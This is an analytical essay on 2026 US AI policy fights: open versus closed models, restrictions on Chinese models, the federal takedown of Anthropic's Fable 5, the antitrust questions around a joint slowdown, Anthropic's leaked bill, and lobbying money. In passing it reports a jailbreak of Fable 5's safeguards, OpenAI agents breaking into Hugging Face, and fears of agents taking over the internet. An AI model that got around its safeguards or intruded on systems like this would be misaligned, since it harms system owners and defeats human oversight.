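According to Hedlin, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months. In congressional testimony, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute cited an estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. This second estimate compares models by country rather than by whether they are open or closed.

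The estimate is consistent with arguments on both sides. People who want restrictions can say that any hacking ability a closed developer restricts will be available in a free, downloadable model about half a year later. Their opponents can reply that restricting open models would gain only a few months, and that defenders will need equally capable models when attackers get them.

The two House chairmen who investigated Chinese models wrote in the foreword to their November report, House Homeland Security Committee (2026), that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. An American developer had judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity.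 But five months is within the institute's range, so the example fits the estimate and doesn't show that the gap had suddenly closed.

Four to seven months is long enough for software companies with early access to the best models to fix many flaws, but probably too short to prepare for an engineered virus. The institute measured cyber capabilities, so its figure doesn't show how far open models lag in biology, which worries Amodei most. A sensible policy could let defenders use the delay to fix software while setting a much stricter limit on biological abilities.

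In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the chairmen cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack supports the concern about open weights, but it also supports Amodei's objection to a ban on business use, since barring companies such as Airbnb from running Qwen would not have protected the banks.

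### The House chairmen's report

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, began their investigation in April and published the report on 20 November. They questioned Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, and consulted frontier developers, cybersecurity executives and federal agencies.

Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the figures that Airbnb and DoorDash supplied. Chinese models helped Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarized roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed, and thought one of the models would take six months to replace. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

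Garbarino and Moolenaar compared this to Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment American telephone carriers kept buying despite official warnings. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is imperfect because weights on an American server keep working without any contact with their developer. The committees accepted that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. But a downloaded model may still have hidden flaws, and it is harder to trace than network equipment once other companies have adapted and renamed it. The chairmen also noted that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so models that are free now may later require payment.

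The report has 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include:

- a national effort to build American open-weight models;
- a standard for recording where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists a product's AI components;
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure;
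- systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

The chairmen also want to penalize illicit extraction, their term for using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to copy American models.

American open-weight developers would gain the most from this list. Nvidia, Meta and Reflection could receive public support while the government kept their Chinese competitors out of part of the market. Cybersecurity companies could sell the inventories and evaluations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would gain from penalties for extraction, and some federal contractors would switch to their models. But a good, free American model would compete with them for other customers, so the report is a poor match for what a closed-model company would request. Airbnb and DoorDash would bear some of the cost.

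Other proposals would divide the gains differently. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. Closed developers have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes requiring any company that uses this protection to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. A company that mainly wanted to keep out open competitors would dislike that condition.

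### Restrictions on government use

Congress and the administration have mostly targeted the government's own purchases, where they face less resistance from business.

| Measure | What it covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order | DeepSeek products in federal civilian agencies, and other companies' products built with them | Dated 24 July 2026, published 20 October |
| China FIREWALL Act | Chinese models throughout the federal government, and software that relies on them | Introduced 1 October |
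| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Defence Department use of models from at least ten Chinese developers, and of models derived from them | Proposed |
| Disclosure plan | Private companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion on 20 November |

The Homeland Security order happens to have the same date as the open letter. The order doesn't stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). China's commerce ministry still accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and undermining "a fair competitive market environment" (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

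Section 1651 would also affect American companies that build on restricted models. Zhou reports that it covers models substantially derived from restricted ones through fine-tuning, distillation or merging. That would probably include the Kimi-based model from Anysphere, an American company, so the Defence Department could not use it even if it ran on American servers.

By 20 November, the United States had not imposed the sanctions over distillation that Bessent threatened in July. The State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies in October, but for a different offence. *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026), an Associated Press report, ties them to a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing trade secrets.

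The disclosure plan would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage such use without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Moolenaar welcomed the idea, though it is much milder than his own report. Diplomacy may explain this caution just as well as the companies' letter. In the spring, an analyst quoted in O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* said that Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before a visit to Beijing.

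### How the predictions fare on each side

Both sides included sincere advocates and companies with money at stake. Mahmood's institute and FDD, which had no models to sell, pressed for tougher action against Chinese AI. EleutherAI, which had defended open research in Brussels and Sacramento, signed the letter alongside companies worth trillions of dollars. If having commercial allies discredits a cause, it discredits the case for open weights at least as much as the case for restricting them.

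Prediction 2, that firms lobby for rules they gain from, fits the lobbying over distillation but not over a ban on Chinese models. Anthropic took its distillation complaint about Alibaba to the Senate, but argued against barring American businesses from using Chinese models. OpenAI and Google signed a letter against restrictions that would have helped them. Companies that profit from open models also organised quickly against restrictions, though signing a letter takes almost no effort.

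Penalties for distillation are also the clearest support for prediction 3, that firms favour details that burden rivals. Amodei did not ask for anything like Section 1651's rule on derived models, which would hurt American application companies as well as Chinese developers. The letter's signatories, for their part, asked the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and much of any money spent on this would go to Nvidia and the cloud companies.

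Prediction 4, that moral advocates do the public talking, fails for the supporters of openness. The companies made the public-interest case themselves, much as in the covert alliance Smith and Yandle describe, where a business adopts moral language and needs no separate Baptists. On the other side, members of Congress and officials did most of the talking, and Amodei argued for his own measures. A company's position was also a poor guide to its staff's views. In a petition published on 28 July, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, joined more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers in asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development. Days earlier, OpenAI had signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models.

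Security advocates supported a ban on business use, but no large AI company publicly asked for one, and it has not happened. This fits prediction 5, that a rule with only one kind of backer usually fails. But hundreds of companies opposed restrictions and the president was negotiating with China, so the ban might have failed even with a bootlegger's support. It is too early to test prediction 1, about durable rules, because the oldest measure, the DeepSeek order, dates only from July.

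Prediction 6, that a firm's support ends when its gain ends, could soon be tested. If Anthropic's technical defences work as well as it reports, the company gains less from a law against distillation, and a pure bootlegger would stop pushing for one. Nvidia and Reflection oppose restrictions on Chinese models, but those restrictions become more profitable for them as Beam and other American open models improve. Whether the two firms continue to oppose them will also help test the prediction.

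## Federal control of model releases in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then shut the models down for everyone. Two days earlier, news outlets had reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the federal government to have the power to block dangerous models. Critics had long said that Anthropic wanted such powers to hold back its competitors, but in this case the government used one against Anthropic.

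Two more disputes followed that autumn. In September Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together, and in October a bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked to the press. Some of the bill's angriest critics were safety advocates, who would be Anthropic's allies in Andreessen's account.

### The shutdown of Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which ordered a voluntary programme for testing frontier models before release and stated that nothing in that section authorised a mandatory licence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. He wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

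Axios expected people to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, and some did. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* called restrictions on open source the first pillar of Amodei's plan. It compared regulatory capture to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic could pass it.

Fable 5 was a commercial version of Mythos with strict safeguards against misuse. Within days of its release, officials learned of a "jailbreak", a way around some of those safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that the concern was about cybersecurity tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it a detailed written justification for its position. According to Dean Ball's *Leviathan Waking*, published in Hyperdimensional, officials wanted the model withdrawn,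 Anthropic left it up, and the Commerce Department turned to export controls.

The directive applied to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that it did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which is probably how a power over foreign trade affected users in California. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

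Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison 2026). According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day under an agreement. The model had been offline for nearly three weeks.

The shutdown is evidence against the view that release controls serve Anthropic, but it isn't conclusive. Amodei had asked for tests that every frontier developer would have to pass, but the government issued an order against one company. A company could want the general rule as a barrier to competitors and still resent the order. The shutdown probably benefited OpenAI, Google and other developers commercially, since their models stayed available, but Ball's account gives no sign that any of them asked for it.

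The episode shows that closed-model companies are unusually exposed to this kind of power. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 at once because every copy ran on computers that it or a partner controlled. If Meta had published the weights of a similar model, the same order would have achieved very little. Because only closed developers can comply with a recall, a standing duty to recall models favours them, but they also have the most to lose if officials can order a withdrawal whenever they like. A closed-model company that cared only about profit would therefore want strict limits on any power to withdraw a model after release.

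People who had opposed Anthropic's policies did not welcome the shutdown. Adam Thierer, who had called the senators' 2023 letter to Meta a threat to open source, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wrote that it was "nothing to celebrate" (R Street Institute, *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, 2026). They expected unexplained orders to make every company slower to release new models.

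Ball, who says he is predisposed to sympathise with the administration, concluded that frontier developers now needed the government's approval in practice, regardless of the executive order's terms. Anthropic was already fighting the Department of War's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk, and Ball thought political hostility had influenced what should have been a technical judgement. He wanted Congress to pass a law that restrained officials as well as companies. Drug law, for example, requires the FDA to explain in writing why it rejects a drug and allows the manufacturer to appeal.

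LawAI, a legal research group, called a draft federal bill known as GAAIA the best attempt yet at a framework for frontier AI. But it said Congress should not pass the bill unless it is changed to displace fewer state laws and provide somewhat stronger federal powers.

The White House chose another voluntary arrangement instead. In early August it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies and agreed on a framework for reviewing models, which it did not publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Unpublished rules give an advantage to the companies that were at the meeting, even if nobody wrote them for that purpose. Since those companies included Meta and Nvidia, the advantage went to large companies, not to closed ones in particular.

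### Why a joint slowdown raises an antitrust question

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on safety research.

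His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

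Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination in the middle step was "legally challenging" and would need government support. To see why, suppose two companies can each spend $5 billion to release a better model six months early. If only one does, it takes $8 billion in profit from the other. Each company is therefore $3 billion better off releasing early, whatever the other does. If both release early, neither gains customers and each has spent $5 billion. Both would profit from an agreement to wait, but their customers would get the better model six months later.

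A sincere safety agreement has the same structure. Each company would prefer to be careful but fears losing business if it does so alone, and an agreement removes that fear. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The plan might work because it would remove this competitive pressure, which antitrust law is meant to preserve.

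The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit output. A claim of safety does not by itself justify such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. In June, Felstead (2026) had warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause of the kind Anthropic was already discussing.

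Any company may slow down on its own, but a private agreement among companies to do so could be illegal. They may still lobby together for a law that slows all of them. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since the 1960s, even when its aim is to restrain competition, and Yandle's bootleggers rely on this protection.

### The waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate the pace of AI development. Accounts differ on its scope. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes a narrow waiver for safety talks. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging",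 meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman supported the call and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. He also said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

Within about a week, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Altman's remark can support either side, because he may have meant that OpenAI would take precautions on its own, which is legal, or that the companies would coordinate without permission, which is what the subscribers allege.

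The subscribers face the usual difficulty of proving a tacit coalition. Parallel statements show that companies want the same thing, but American courts require evidence of an agreement. Amodei's public request for permission suggests that he did not think the companies had an agreement yet. The commitment on evaluators that Altman matched does not limit how quickly either company can release models.

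Critics with very different politics thought the companies were acting in their own interest. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column on the conservative site The Patriot Post, told the companies to stop "pretending antitrust law has to be suspended". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse but proposed a way to structure safety talks. Noah (2026), in The New Republic's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

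The political scientist Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejected Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because the threat of government penalties backs those supervisors but not METR. Karpf's objection supports more government regulation, whereas Andreessen uses the same suspicion to argue for less.

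In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether companies that slow down together for safety need special protection. One of the two positions it gave them to respond to was that companies need no exemption, because existing law can recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. According to its summary, the experts weighed whether existing law is enough or agencies should give clearer guidance. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argued that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies have long been able to ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.

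If Miller is right, companies can probably share test methods and reports of dangerous incidents without a waiver. They would need one mainly for a binding limit on how fast they improve their products, which is the part of Amodei's plan that most resembles a cartel. This resemblance is a good argument for having a government agency set any such limit, because an agency doesn't profit from setting it too low.

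### Would a slowdown hurt open models?

Prediction 3 is that firms favour details that burden their rivals. Amodei had answered this charge in August, after Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he replied that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". In the longer text reproduced in The Code, he said Anthropic tried to design proposals that slowed frontier companies and helped smaller ones. His example was the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which employees of AI companies had published in July. He said Anthropic's preferred version would limit only the very best models and leave alone the companies that were catching up.

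That version would help open-weight developers. If the leaders delayed their next models by six months while everyone else continued at the same speed, the best open models would close much of the gap, and customers would have less reason to pay for Claude. Ordinary cartels have the same weakness, since members lose business to any competitor that stays out.

A cartel therefore needs a way to restrain outsiders. Chip controls and mandatory tests before release, both part of Amodei's wider programme, could do this. Amodei has separate safety arguments for both, but combined with a slowdown they would protect the leading companies much better than a slowdown alone. The accusation of bootlegging would be far stronger if the companies asked for limits on developers behind the frontier, but Amodei asked for the opposite.

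### The bill that leaked

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill on 16 October. Anthropic's representatives had been quietly presenting it to members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions.

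The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic took these thresholds from California law, including SB 53. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to order the block, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

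Independent evaluators would register with the department and check each developer's models. Developers could pay for these checks, but not on terms that rewarded a favourable finding. An evaluator who discovered an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July.

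| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Standards and licensing | Evaluators certify themselves |
| Blocking a dangerous model | Easier | Commerce must prove its case in federal court |
| State laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53 and RAISE | Displaces them | Displaces them |
| State orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | No special bar | Forbids them |
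| Security, containment failures and automated AI research | Weaker provisions | Stronger provisions |

The draft required the court to decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than under existing law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

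Hashim also objected that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because state laws would be displaced, only Congress could strengthen the rules, even though Anthropic itself says the field is changing extremely fast.

The provisions that Hashim and Stanciuc describe do not distinguish between open and closed models, but in practice they would have made it harder to stop an open release. Suppose a developer plans to publish weights that would help a skilled person build a biological weapon. The risk may be foreseeable, but the department might struggle to prove that it was imminent before anyone had downloaded the model. Afterward, a court order would come too late. A company trying to use the law against open competitors would have asked for a lower burden of proof for irreversible releases, and it could have defended that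 request on safety grounds.

The draft makes more sense as protection from the government. The Commerce Department had taken Fable 5 offline without going to court, over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. Under the draft's main procedure, the department would have had to convince a judge that the jailbreak threatened dozens of lives or a billion dollars. Hashim saw the bill as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious administration that had attacked it.

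### Mowshowitz's objections and Anthropic's defence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised amendments to SB 1047 as thezvi, objected both to particular clauses and to the draft's effect on negotiations in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a draft from Anthropic gives members of Congress a starting point for negotiation, so a weak draft suggests to them that even the company most associated with safety would accept weak rules.

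Mowshowitz's main practical objection was to the court procedure. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, had compared it to urgent action against workplace hazards or dangerous chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that those dangers are ordinary in size, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. Even under workplace safety law, he noted, a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the other side. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, with a quick way to challenge the decision. He accepted that officials might abuse this power or threaten to, but he thought Fable 5 had shown that they already had it in practice, without a proper procedure.

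Whether the government should block first depends partly on how the developer distributes the model. If the government wrongly withdraws a closed model, customers lose access for a few days or weeks. If it wrongly allows one, it can still withdraw it later. But if it lets a developer publish dangerous weights, it cannot recall them. Mowshowitz's argument is therefore strongest for open-weight models before release, and a law that followed it closely would suit closed-model companies better than Anthropic's own draft would.

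Cimino defended the draft as an attempt to put Anthropic's published framework into legal language, because congressional offices had asked what that would look like. He said it left out some of what Anthropic wanted, and that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to draft. He also said the company had always wanted pre-emption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that the draft preserved the right to sue for harm and state laws on child protection and whistleblowers. He called the pre-emption language "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would rewrite it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.

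He added that the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. If so, the Commerce Department could still repeat what it did in June, and the draft would have given Anthropic less protection than its critics assumed. Stanciuc's report that no other agency or official could suspend a model is hard to reconcile with his account. A court might have had to decide which reading was right.

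Other critics objected to a company writing its own rules at all. Some complained that technology firms were dictating "acceptable body counts", in the words of Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) answered that setting a threshold for blocking a model doesn't mean accepting smaller harms. Neely, a consultant, gave Anthropic some credit for proposing a test that a court could enforce, but warned that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet, and that the important choices concern definitions and burdens of proof.

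### When the Baptists reject the text

Yandle's coalition holds together only while both groups want the same rule. In October, safety advocates rejected Anthropic's bill. The bootleggers-and-Baptists model predicts little about such a refusal, except that the company loses the moral support it needs. Anthropic quickly promised to rewrite the bill, which fits that prediction well. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as a company long seen as promoting safety that was now on the defensive.

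Prediction 4 holds that moral advocates supply the public voice and watch enforcement. This dispute fits the second half, since Calvin, Bullock and Mowshowitz concentrated on exactly how the government would enforce the bill. But they did not speak for Anthropic, which had its own public voice in Amodei. They could object only because someone leaked the text. Had it stayed confidential, congressional offices might have assumed the draft was what the safety movement wanted, because Anthropic's reputation would have supplied the moral credibility that Baptists usually provide. This would have been close to Smith and Yandle's covert form of alliance.

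Prediction 3 did badly, because none of the reported provisions specifically raised a rival's costs. The draft's most criticised details reduced the burden on every frontier developer, including Meta and OpenAI. Weak audits may even help a careless competitor more than a careful one. This is ordinary self-interested lobbying, in which a company asks for lighter regulation of itself, as OpenAI did in Brussels.

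Prediction 2, that firms lobby for rules they gain from, has clearer support here than in 2023, because Anthropic wrote a bill and took it to Congress. Prediction 6, that a firm's support ends when its gain ends, also has some support. Amodei asked in June for the government to have the power to block models, the government blocked his product two days later, and by October his company wanted that power to be very hard to use. But in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Those speed limits would heavily burden a leading company, which is hard to explain if Anthropic supports only rules it gains from.

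The shutdown itself had no coalition behind it and lasted less than three weeks. This is consistent with what predictions 1 and 5 suggest for a rule without both kinds of backer. However, the shutdown ended through an agreement between the government and the affected company, and one short-lived order is a very small test.

The split clearly changed what Anthropic asked for, but its effect on the chances of a federal law is much less certain. A text that safety advocates denounce is harder to present as a safety bill, and under prediction 5 it should usually fail. Yet Cimino also said that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any bill that doesn't limit regulation at the state or federal level. A stricter bill with narrower pre-emption might win back the advocates but lose those members. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*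 (2026) reports that on 7 December Amodei called the document less than a formal bill and said that his team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the text.

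## Lobbying, election money and market prices

Anthropic's draft bill became public only through a leak. Lobbying budgets are easier to follow because US law requires companies to report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. Meta, which publishes the Llama models, spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent slightly less than that in the first half of the year.

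A company's spending shows which causes it thought worth paying for, though it doesn't prove the company's motives. If closed-model companies want regulation to protect them from open competitors, we would expect them to spend money promoting it, as liquor stores in Arkansas paid to keep neighbouring counties dry.

### Six lobbying budgets

| Company | Average per quarter, 2025 | Average per quarter, 2026 |
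|---|---|---|
| Meta | $6.6 million | $5.9 million (third quarter only) |
| Google | $3.3 million | About $3.3 million (first half) |
| Microsoft | $2.3 million | About $2.5 million (first half) |
| Nvidia | $1.2 million | Under $2 million (second quarter only) |
| Anthropic | Over $1 million (third quarter only) | $1.8 million (first half) |
| OpenAI | About $0.7 million | $1.1 million (first half) |

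Most of the 2025 averages come from annual totals in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). OpenAI's comes from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, and Anthropic's from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The half-year figures for 2026 come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article. Nvidia's figure is an upper limit, because *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports only that it spent less than Anthropic's $1.97 million that quarter.

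Lobbying spending is growing fastest at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two specialists in closed models. Compared with the first half of 2025, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) counts about $7.5 million from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year before. POGO, a government watchdog, reports higher totals than the other tallies, so its figures aren't directly comparable with theirs. Some of Anthropic's increase was probably defensive, since the company was fighting the Department of War's supply-chain designation and lost Fable 5 to an export order in June.

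These totals cover far more than AI, since Meta, for example, also lobbies on privacy, online safety, digital taxes and copyright. But if AI took up more than about 11% of Meta's lobbying in 2025, Meta spent more on AI than OpenAI spent on all its lobbying. The ranking is similar when only AI work is counted. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* names Microsoft, Meta and Google as the biggest spenders. Fortune (2026) found that the six companies in the table employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, of whom 174 worked for Google's parent company or Meta.

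A lobbying report lists the issues and bills that lobbyists discussed, but it gives only the total spending for the quarter, not the amount for each bill. It needn't state whether the company wanted a bill to pass. If Anthropic reports work on a federal AI law, a reader can't tell whether it lobbied for stricter testing, for limits to the government's powers or for a clause that would hurt Meta. The filings can therefore show that a company was active, which is part of prediction 2, but they provide almost no evidence on prediction 3, which concerns details that burden rivals.

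### Two election networks and their donors

It is easier to tell which side election money supports. Most of it passes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Public First launched a few months later to counter it and wants stronger safeguards. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, try to defeat candidates they consider too close to the industry.

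| Group | Main sources of money | General election results, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Lost its three competitive races, won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic's researchers and Dario Amodei; Anthropic gave $40 million to an affiliated non-profit | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |
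| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Every candidate they targeted lost |

The donors and results come from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide by the head of the Higher Ground Institute. It uses a tracker of federal filings to put spending on races at $27.9 million for the industry side and $44.4 million for groups that favour regulation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

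So the side that wanted more regulation spent more on the races, but it isn't clear how much of its money was commercial. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its donation on elections. If that condition covers the full $40 million, none of it is in the $44.4 million. The gift still helps, because the group can use it to pay for staff and public campaigns and spend more of its other money on candidates.

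Much of the rest came from individuals. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, lists researchers at OpenAI and Redwood, a safety research organisation, among the donors. Another donor, Jacob Eliosoff, runs a cryptocurrency fund and said he began giving after seeing how Leading the Future raised money and backed candidates. He feared that politicians would stay silent if a rich opponent could punish them for speaking. Curi also notes that safety groups have long received money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy with close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic.

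The other side's filings also have gaps. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Such payments can hide who ultimately received the money and what it was for.

### Alex Bores and the general election

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of what they spent on all primaries.

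Bores lost, so the network that spent less got the result it wanted. That network may have gained little, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores thought the spending had "served to elevate the issue of AI."

Leading the Future then became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. Brockman had cancelled a second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

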